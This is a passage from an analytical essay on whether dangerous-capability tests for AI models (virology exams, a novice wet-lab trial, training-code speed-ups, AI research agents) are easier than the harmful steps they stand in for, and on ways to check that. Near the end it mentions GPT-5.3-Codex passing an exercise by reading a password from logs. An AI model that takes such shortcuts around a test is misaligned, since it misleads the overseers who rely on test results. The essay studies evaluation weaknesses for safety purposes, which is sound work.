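This is a problem for Ho and Berg's general rule that a low score on these tests is a good sign and a high score is ambiguous. If the harmful step doesn't require the tested skill, a low score is reassuring only because models that are bad at one kind of biology question tend to be bad at the rest. That pattern comes from past models, and a new model might not follow it.

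Ho and Berg also asked how well the tests address two objections from people who doubt that language models make biological weapons more likely. One is that the work takes physical skill, which written questions don't test. The other is that it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They find both objections partly right, but think people overstate the first, since virologists don't usually focus on physical skill when discussing the risk. They conclude that the tests don't provide strong evidence that models can help amateurs make such weapons, but don't rule it out either. They therefore think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out the danger.

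### Do models and experts find the same biology tests hard?

A test would be a misleading proxy if experts found it easy but models failed it. In 2023 an evaluator could have found several candidates. Ho and Berg plotted model scores against expert scores on public biology tests, including LAB-Bench's questions on figures, sequences, protocols and DNA assembly. Models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023. By June 2025 they had clearly outscored the experts on most tests and were approaching full marks, which left too few mistakes to compare.

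Zhang and colleagues offer a better comparison because their tests were still hard. They gave questions from several biology tests to people with no biology background, whose degrees were in subjects such as English and film. These novices could use leading models from mid-2025 for some questions and only the internet for others. Experts had earlier taken the same tests without AI.

| Test | Experts without AI | Novices with models |
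|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.5% | 25.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 41.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.2% | 27.7% |

Experts scored slightly higher on the molecular biology test than on the pathogen test, while novices with models scored much lower on molecular biology than on pathogens. The models alone don't explain the difference, because they also did better on molecular biology, scoring about 49% there and 41% on pathogens. The novices matched the models on the pathogen test but scored only about half as high as the models on molecular biology.

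Chance may account for part of this, since each test had 40 to 60 questions and about two participants per question. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Still, the result matters for arguments about misuse, where a person works with a model, because the two together may not find the same tests hard even if models and experts do.

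A longer virology task shows how much difficulty depends on the materials provided. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an expert-level design challenge and allowed up to 13 hours for it. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. They had science backgrounds and could program, but their scores were probably high mainly because everyone received the published paper behind the task. Zhang and colleagues think this reduced a literature search to reading one paper. A test that looks much harder than an exam question can become easier once the solver has the right document, which a real attacker might also have.

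### The laboratory trial

All these tests take place on a screen, but for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

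The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the methods. They had to find a protocol themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks modelled the essential steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

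| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

No difference in this table was statistically significant. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that a beginner with AI would succeed at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as often as one without. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 85%. People with AI also got further into the work. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people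 completed the step with AI than without.

### Why the exam results did not carry over

Zhang and colleagues tested largely the same generation of models and found that the models raised novices' accuracy on written questions from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, the best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, and the main outcome didn't improve.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions get good answers from models because experts write them. An expert knows the technical terms and notices wrong answers, whereas a beginner, as Righetti had warned, may not know what to ask and may follow a bad suggestion for days. The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more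 useful than any single model, which suggests that much of what they needed was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

DNA assembly is the clearest example of test performance that didn't carry over to lab work. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on VCT and on tests of protocols and DNA assembly. In the laboratory, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with access to models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but their requests were correct about as often.

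The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which people usually learn by working alongside someone experienced. Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This goes against the idea that models trained on text will help least with hands-on work. Step-by-step instructions for growing cells are easy to ask for and follow, and the models gave them. Choosing the right pieces of DNA is mostly text work, but a small mistake ruins the result.

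### What one trial cannot settle

The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were much lower. At those rates, they calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The success rates also suggest that the same few people did well at everything. If success at DNA assembly had been unrelated to success with the virus, about two people in each group would have finished all three core tasks, even allowing for the fact that participants could not start on the virus until they had succeeded with the cells. Five people in one group and four in the other did. The main result therefore depended heavily on how many unusually capable beginners happened to be in each group.

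The other problem is that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Participants got GPT-5 only at the start of the seventh week, so they had about two weeks to use it. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, since newer systems with specialised tools make fewer errors in handling sequences and protocols.

The trial is also a proxy for the harmful step. If a company argued that its model is safe because beginners in such a trial mostly failed, it would be assuming that the trial is easier than making a dangerous virus. Much about the trial was easier. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified the DNA assembly, and Active Site notes that the virus they chose is generally simpler to produce than influenza. But the trial was harder in other respects. An attacker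 could have more than the trial's 156 hours, some prior training, and longer to practise with the models. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although models can examine a photograph of a failed experiment. That may not have mattered, because people who uploaded more images or used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that people may take such a study to show "no risk" when its design could not have detected one. It ranks laboratory trials above written tests as evidence, and counts only Active Site's trial as large enough. Hong and colleagues found that earlier hands-on studies were rare and mostly small (ten participants or fewer) or short. Active Site plans to repeat its trial, but nobody appears to have published a comparable one with 2026 models.

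Trials like this one take too long to run on every new model before release. According to METR, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the written tests LAB-Bench and VCT cost an estimated $2.9 million and $0.4 million. METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the written tests, which companies could still run on every new model.

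### What the experts expected

Designers who choose a proxy depend on expert judgement about what is hard, and two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute tested that judgement. The earlier one, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on VCT only after 2030. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

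The later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's results before they were known. The group consisted of 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Who made the forecast (median) | Would complete the core tasks with internet only | Would complete them with models |
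|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Virologists know this work better than anyone else in the survey, yet they were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the order of the three groups held up in most of Parry and colleagues' checks.

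In the two studies, experts thought the written test was further beyond the models, and the laboratory work more within reach, than they were. Both errors made the test and the laboratory work look closer in difficulty than they are. This is harmless for someone who uses VCT as the easier proxy, because the real margin was wider than the experts believed, but experts could overestimate the margin in another case.

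Experts also misjudged the difficulty of individual laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard because people learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. DNA assembly and virus production proved much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. An evaluator who picked DNA assembly as an easy stand-in for growing cells would have been wrong about which task was harder even for people, apart from any difference between what people and models find difficult.

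### Faster training code, without faster research

The feared outcome in AI research is that models speed up AI development so much that people can no longer keep up with the risks. In one of Anthropic's tests for this, a model gets the code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster. Anthropic's models achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026.

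The figure of 52 measures how much faster one program runs, not how much faster researchers work. If it were a good measure of how much AI accelerates research, Anthropic's work should have sped up dramatically, but the company's September 2026 system card found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. The figure also comes from the kind of task that suits models best, because a computer can score every attempt.

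Research also has many parts, and the slow ones limit how fast the whole project can go. Even if a model did one part instantly, the project would go twice as fast only if that part had taken half the time. Somebody still has to choose the question, wait for experiments to run and decide what the results mean.

Measuring the pace of research directly avoids the need for a proxy, but unlike a test, it can't give a warning before the harm. It would detect a doubling of the pace only after it had begun, and a sustained doubling only after it had lasted for some time. The company is also measuring itself, and has to separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as more staff or computing power.

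### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the parts of research that a computer can't score. They used two papers that separate groups of researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an AI agent the research question from each paper, without the paper itself, and asked it to write a paper good enough for a top conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data differ from its training data.

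The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for experiments on rented graphics chips, and full use of a computer and the internet. The original researchers then graded the resulting papers as if reviewing them for the conference, and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The agents' failures were in judgement. In one run, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half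 of their model budget unspent. Their AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research.

Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but they didn't. The group gave a median 30% chance that the papers would earn at least a weak acceptance, which was closer to the result. As with the virology forecasts, knowledgeable people underestimated how well models would do at the part that is easiest to check.

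This small study covers only two papers, and the graders had their own approach to the same question and knew that an AI had written the papers. When the researchers repeated one of the two with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, they saw almost all of the same failures, so the choice of model and tools doesn't fully explain them. They plan to test stronger models next.

The study could also give false reassurance. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research, as opposed to steadily improving a score on a well-defined task. If it is mostly the latter, models that do all the engineering could greatly speed up AI development even if every paper they wrote was rejected. Writing a publishable paper would then be harder for them than causing that speedup, so failing at it would be weak evidence of safety. Models might keep failing at it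 after research speeds up, whereas they passed the training-code task long before any such speedup.

### When a model passes and nothing happens

The difficulty ordering is a claim only about models that fail the test, so none of these passes is a counterexample to it. If the test is easier than helping beginners in the laboratory, we would expect to see models that do well on VCT but give beginners little help there.

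The passes make the test less useful as an alarm. Suppose a test has become so easy that models pass it 95% of the time if they can't do the harmful step and 99% if they can. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can do the step, a pass raises that estimate only to about 21%, while a failure would lower it to about 5%. Failing the test is therefore still sound evidence of inability, but hardly any new model fails a test this easy.

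The virology forecasts may show people ignoring a warning sign. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and said it would be 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on VCT. AI then matched them, but when the institute surveyed people about the laboratory trial later that year, the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the participants and the definition of an outbreak were different. After learning the trial's results, the group lowered its median to 0.2%.

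Lowering the estimate was reasonable, but doing so habitually is risky. A developer who has seen several models pass a test without harm will be inclined to discount the next pass too, and can't tell from the score when that has become a mistake. SecureBio's essay points out that in biology, wrongly declaring a model safe is far worse than raising a false alarm. An early alarm also gives people time to prepare. METR's post estimates that companies probably needed months to build their recent filters for questions about weapons. A company that waited for a trial to show a large effect before starting would have a dangerous model and no tested filters.

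## How can the ordering be tested instead of assumed?

In the laboratory trial, experts misjudged what beginners would find hard, so a developer who claims that a proxy is easier than a harmful step needs more than expert opinion. Nobody can run the harmful step, but evaluators can count how often such claims turn out wrong for harmless tasks, rate the harmful step from a description of it, or run a safe task that is much closer to it than the proxy is.

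### Counting failures on safe pairs

The most direct check is to estimate the violation rate, which takes four steps:

1. Collect safe tasks from the same field as the threat, including some that are about as demanding as the real step.
2. For each hard task, ask the people who design the developer's proxies to choose an easier one, before any model attempts either.
3. Run a range of models on both tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts as in the developer's real tests.
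4. Keep only the cases in which a model did the harder task, and count how often it failed the easier one.

The Dutch word puzzles gave violation rates between 5% and 44% for random pairs. A developer needs the rate for pairs that its own staff choose, because the safety argument depends on their judgement. Choosing the pairs in advance also stops staff from dropping awkward ones later.

In an invented example, models did the harder task in 200 cases and failed the easier one in 6 of them. The violation rate is 3%, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 6.4%. The earlier Bayes calculation started from a 20% chance that the model can do the real step and assumed that an incapable model fails the proxy 90% of the time. With those assumptions, a failed proxy leaves a 0.8% chance that the model is capable, or about 1.7% at the top of the interval.

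| Failures on the easier task, out of 200 | Violation rate | Top of the 95% interval | Chance the model is capable after a failed proxy | The same, at the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 3% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 10% | 15% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

The interval is right only if the 200 cases are independent, and they usually won't be. Suppose they came from ten models attempting the same 20 pairs, and all six failures were on one pair. With only one bad pair in a sample of 20, the true share of bad pairs could be as high as 25%. If models failed every bad pair as often as they failed this one (six times in ten), the violation rate would be 15% and the remaining chance about 4%. Adding pairs therefore helps more than adding models.

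Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a lot of data. Evaluators would need about 370 independent cases without a failure to bring the top of the confidence interval below 1%. That is feasible for hacking exercises that a computer can score, but far from feasible in biology, where each hard task might be a laboratory trial.

A bigger problem is that safe pairs may not resemble the dangerous one. Both tasks in a safe pair have to be gradable, and developers train models hardest on gradable tasks. A messy real step may be harder for a model than a tidy task that looks equally difficult, which would make the count too pessimistic. But the real step may also allow shortcuts or thousands of attempts that tests usually exclude, which would make the count too optimistic. The sample also contains only hard tasks that some model has already done, so evaluators are extrapolating if the real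 step is harder than all of them.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, suggested a partial remedy in a podcast interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. When evaluators adjust a model's prompts and tools on one set of tasks and then test it on another, she said, the two sets should ideally differ as much as the tests differ from the real world. For pairs, this means choosing tasks that differ in format, length and setting about as much as the proxy differs from the real step. Pairs of nearly identical tasks would give a violation rate that is too low.

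### The order in which models learn tasks

Evaluators can run the same tasks on a model's checkpoints (copies saved during training), or on successive released models, and record when the success rate on each task first reaches a fixed threshold. If models always learn tasks like the proxy before tasks like the real step, a model that still fails the proxy probably can't do the step yet.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, measured the order in which open models from four families learned 91 small tasks. They tested about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model's training. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then putting it in capitals. They ranked the tasks by when each model reached 80% accuracy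 on them. The rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, so models trained on different data learned these tasks in much the same order.

The order of parts and wholes was less reliable. A chained task contains its parts, so one would expect models to learn the parts first. Models learned the chained task no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. The expected order therefore failed in 22 cases (29%), even though Liu and colleagues counted ties in its favour.

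Some of these reversals are probably noise, since many of the learning curves were irregular. Each one also lasts only from when the model learns the chained task until it learns the part, so the violation rate at a random point in training could be much lower than 29%. Still, containment is the strongest reason developers give for thinking a proxy is easier, and here models often passed the chained task before the part it contains.

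The order was more regular in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), where a model trained on artificial arithmetic problems learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. But that experiment defined difficulty only by length, whereas a proxy task and the real harmful step differ in many ways at once.

The order also depends on the pass mark. Liu and colleagues found a consistent order across models only when they counted a task as learned at a fixed accuracy. When they used a fraction of each model's own best score instead, the models agreed substantially less. Liu and colleagues suspect that a weak model can reach such a mark without being any good at the task. Evaluators who compare successive models should therefore use the same pass mark for all of them.

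Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curve of a chained task from the curves of tasks that produce similar activity inside the model. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The method can't forecast a dangerous skill without testing for it, because it uses the model's internal activity on prompts from that task that the model answers correctly. The predictions were also worse when they used only the simple tasks, with an average error 0.135 higher on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, so knowing when a model learns the parts is not enough to know when it will combine them.

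The method is inexpensive for developers, who already have the checkpoints, but outsiders can use it only when developers publish them. Researchers have tried it only on models of up to 13 billion parameters, and only on the first phase of training, before the reinforcement learning that may cause much of the unevenness in models' abilities. We still don't know where the real harmful step falls in the order, because no checkpoint has attempted it.

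### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Evaluators can rate a task's demands without running it, so they can rate the harmful step as well as the test task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for rating tasks this way. Each rubric describes one demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, at levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* page.

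The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample, and their consensus had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

This lets researchers compare a model with a task directly. In their illustration, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

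An evaluator could rate a proxy and a real step this way. If the real step demands at least as much as the proxy on every scale, a model that fails the proxy should also fail the step, to the extent that the scales cover the relevant abilities. Suppose the proxy demands level 4 in logical reasoning and level 1 in specialist knowledge, while the real step demands level 2 in reasoning and level 4 in knowledge. People may find the step harder because few have the knowledge. A model at level 3 in reasoning and level 5 in knowledge would probably fail the proxy but complete the step.

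This works only if the ratings predict results on new tasks. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor that uses a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of success. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were left out.

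The last figure is the closest to a developer's situation. When a model can answer one of two unfamiliar questions but not the other, the ratings misidentify the one it can answer about a quarter of the time. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the score was 0.71, so the ratings are wrong 29% of the time. Random pairs include many questions of nearly equal difficulty, so the ratings should be more reliable when the proxy demands much less than the real step. The score on unfamiliar benchmarks fell most for reasoning models, which is discouraging because the strongest models are now all reasoning models.

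Training the predictor for one model takes seconds, and a smaller set of questions gives nearly the same ability profiles. The main difficulty is coverage. The rubrics leave out robotics and tasks with images, so they can't rate manual skill at a laboratory bench. The question set also contains very few good items at level 5 or above, and the best models already succeeded on a fair share of those. A real harmful step that worries evaluators would probably be at level 5 or above.

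### Looking for tasks whose difficulty shifts

Ratings depend on someone's description of a task. Tests for differential item functioning (items that are harder for one group than for another of equal ability) use results instead. Dhar and colleagues, who compared the same problems in different languages, show how to run one:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every problem separately in each language, using the Rasch model.
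2. Pick as anchors the quarter of the problems whose place in the order changed least between languages.
3. Use the anchors to put English and the other language on a common scale, which removes any overall difference in difficulty.
4. Test whether each remaining problem has shifted by more than chance would explain.

On average, 48.3% of the tested maths problems had shifted in difficulty relative to English, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. The average shift was 1.14 Rasch units, almost twice the Educational Testing Service's threshold for a large shift between groups of people. On a second test, of general knowledge, 31.8% of the questions had shifted, by an average of 1.50 units. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points.

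A rough calculation can estimate how shifts of this size would affect an inability argument. It assumes that the proxy and the real step shift independently, and that each shift follows a bell curve centred on zero, with the average size found for the maths problems.

| How much easier the proxy is before any shift | Chance that it ends up harder than the real step |
|---|---|
| 1 Rasch unit | 31% |
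| 2 units | 16% |
| 4 units | 2% |

With a gap of four units, a person who does the real step half the time would pass the proxy 98% of the time. Part of each measured shift is estimation error, which makes these percentages too high. But the groups here are the same models working in two languages, and people and models may differ from each other by more than a model differs between languages.

To use the test on proxies, evaluators would give the same safe tasks to people and models, treating them as the two groups. They could then see what the shifted tasks have in common, such as photographs or counting, and avoid proxies of that kind. Dhar and colleagues similarly recommend retranslating or removing the problems that shifted in translated tests.

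The test needs results from many solvers on every task. The study used 102 models, and nobody has that many at the level of the newest ones. Choosing anchors is also harder when the only groups are people and models. Researchers with 11 languages can see which problems keep about the same difficulty across most of them. With two groups, they would have to pick the problems whose difficulty differed least between the groups they want to compare, which assumes part of the answer.

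### Measuring how similar the proxy is

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes choosing proxies by their similarity to the real step. Its example scheme gives each task 18 ratings. Four describe the thinking involved (such as complexity and expertise), six the fields of knowledge, four the resources, and four the risk (such as how easily others could detect the activity). A formula combines two tasks' ratings into one similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on many proxy-target pairs and work out how similar two tasks must be before results on one predict results on the other.

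No data support any of this yet. In the worked example, a harmless laboratory-design task serves as a proxy for planning how to acquire dangerous biological materials. The similarity between the tasks is 0.78, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. But the paper assumed the numbers that convert similarity into validity, and they would give even a proxy with zero similarity a 68% chance of being valid. The paper also gives two different standards for "valid". The main text requires the proxy to explain more than a quarter of the variation in the target, while the appendix requires a correlation of 0.25, which means explaining about 6% of the variation.

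Even a validated score could not show which task is easier, because it would stay the same if the proxy and the real step swapped places. The individual ratings are more useful for this. In the worked example, the harmful task is rated 0.7 for complexity and 0.8 for expertise, and the proxy is rated 0.6 and 0.7. But experts would supply such ratings, so they would again reflect how hard the tasks are for humans.

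Similarity scores can still help with the pairs method, because evaluators can use them to pick safe pairs that differ about as much as the proxy and the real step do. Validating the scores would be expensive, since every pair needs experiments on people for both tasks. The paper lists nine public studies of uplift on harmful tasks. Four don't give a sample size, and the largest of the rest had 100 participants.

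### Searching for routes around the proxy

All the methods so far assume that the model would attempt the real step in roughly the expected way. To check this, evaluators can list every way to reach the harm, mark which ones need the skill the proxy tests, and pay people to find one that doesn't. Each route that doesn't need that skill then needs its own proxy.

When a model tested with the pairs method does the harder task but fails the easier one, evaluators can read the record of what it did. If they find a shortcut in a safe exercise, as when GPT-5.3-Codex read a password from the logs, they can ask whether the real step has an equivalent shortcut.

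Two teams working separately can also estimate how many routes both have missed. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 10 routes and the other finds 8, with 5 in common. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so it probably found about half of all routes, which suggests 16 in total. The teams have found 13 different routes, so about 3 are missing. The estimate will be too low if the same routes are easy for both teams to find and the same ones are hard, which is likely when the teams have similar training. Using a model as one of the teams might help, since it may find routes that people miss.

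Another useful technique, which Barnes described to Filan, is to fix whatever stopped the model and let it continue. When METR tested an early version of GPT-4, the model was bad at using websites. METR expected better tools to arrive soon, so a person did the browsing, describing pages and clicking where the model asked. The researchers also corrected the model when it referred to text that wasn't there. With this help, GPT-4 usually got past the obstacle and then failed at the next one.

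If a model still fails after an evaluator supplies the piece it was missing, that is much better evidence of inability than a single failure, because an attacker could also have supplied that piece. This test takes little beyond the evaluators' time. However, an evaluator who helps too much ends up doing the task, so the result depends on how much help the evaluator decides to give.

### Safe tasks as hard as the real step

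Karnofsky gives examples of the "limit evals" on which he would base cheaper tests:

- **Basic biological and chemical weapons.** People without expertise, helped by a model, attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work but use harmless materials.
- **Advanced weapons.** People with the skills typical of a second-tier state programme attempt safe tasks that normally take top experts. A precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists fresh from their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.
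- **Hacking.** Professionals use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it, take no sensitive data and report how they got in.
- **Persuasion.** Experts try to change volunteers' votes for much less money per vote than existing campaigns spend.

A model that did well on a test like this might still be unable to cause the harm, but Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility that it can, because they would have no practical way left to find out.

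A limit eval helps mainly by splitting the difficulty assumption into two parts. The first is that the test task is easier than the limit eval. Both tasks are safe, so evaluators can run them on the same models and count how many pass the limit eval but fail the test task. The second is that the limit eval is no harder than the real harmful step, and nobody can test that part.

If the two tasks are about equally hard, that second part has no safety margin, and a small quirk of the test could make it harder than the real step. The argument then has to rely on the test resembling the real step. A limit eval with the same stages, tools and time limits has fewer features that could shift its difficulty. Evaluators can also make the test slightly easier on purpose, for example by supplying equipment or repairing one faulty stage, so that a failure is still some evidence of inability.

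These tests are slow and expensive. Even the $1.9 million laboratory trial with beginners was simpler than a full limit eval. Barnes told Filan that the most realistic test of a model acting alone might take several weeks and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Few people have the expertise to build hard tasks or check that they are fair. In one METR test, an Anthropic research engineer scored zero because they spent the whole time on an ambitious idea that didn't work. When so few people can attempt a task, evaluators can't easily tell whether a low score means that the task is hard, the expert was unlucky or the test is broken.

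### Making developers state the assumption

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation based on AI evaluations should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety arguments, including that their proxies are valid, and to justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers could withhold details that would help attackers. Development of high-risk systems should stop if the assumptions are not published or if the experts do not judge them very likely to be true. A developer could still run tests without justifying its assumptions, but could not use them to argue that a system is safe.

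Most of the methods above take longer than developers usually have before a release, but much of the work carries over from one model to the next. A set of safe pairs, the ratings of a real step and a list of known routes can be reused because they don't depend on the model being tested. Only the test runs have to be repeated, and for hacking they are mostly automatic.

Feasibility is a more serious objection. Showing that a violation rate is below 1% takes hundreds of independent cases, and even then reviewers would have to accept that the safe pairs resemble the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* concedes that many of its assumptions cannot be well justified at present. Applied strictly, the rule could therefore halt the development of the most capable systems until the methods improve.

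Karnofsky argues for a looser approach to safety frameworks in general. He writes that if companies had waited to research every part thoroughly before publishing anything, they could have waited for years while AI kept improving. He would rather they act on educated guesses and refine them. That is a good reason not to demand near-certainty about a proxy before anyone may use it, but developers should still write down what they are assuming so that people can refine it.

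Developers may also choose safe pairs that make their proxies look better than they are. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that national AI safety institutes run a secure register where researchers record an uplift study's design and independent reviewers check it before data collection begins. The same register could hold a developer's pairs and pass marks.

At a minimum, the duty would require a developer to state which proxy stands for which step, why the proxy should be easier for a model, and what evidence the developer has checked. OpenAI did part of this for hacking in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, and Anthropic did in 2025, each in a few sentences. Both gave reasons for the ordering, but a reader would also want to know how often the same reasoning had failed on tasks that anyone can safely run.
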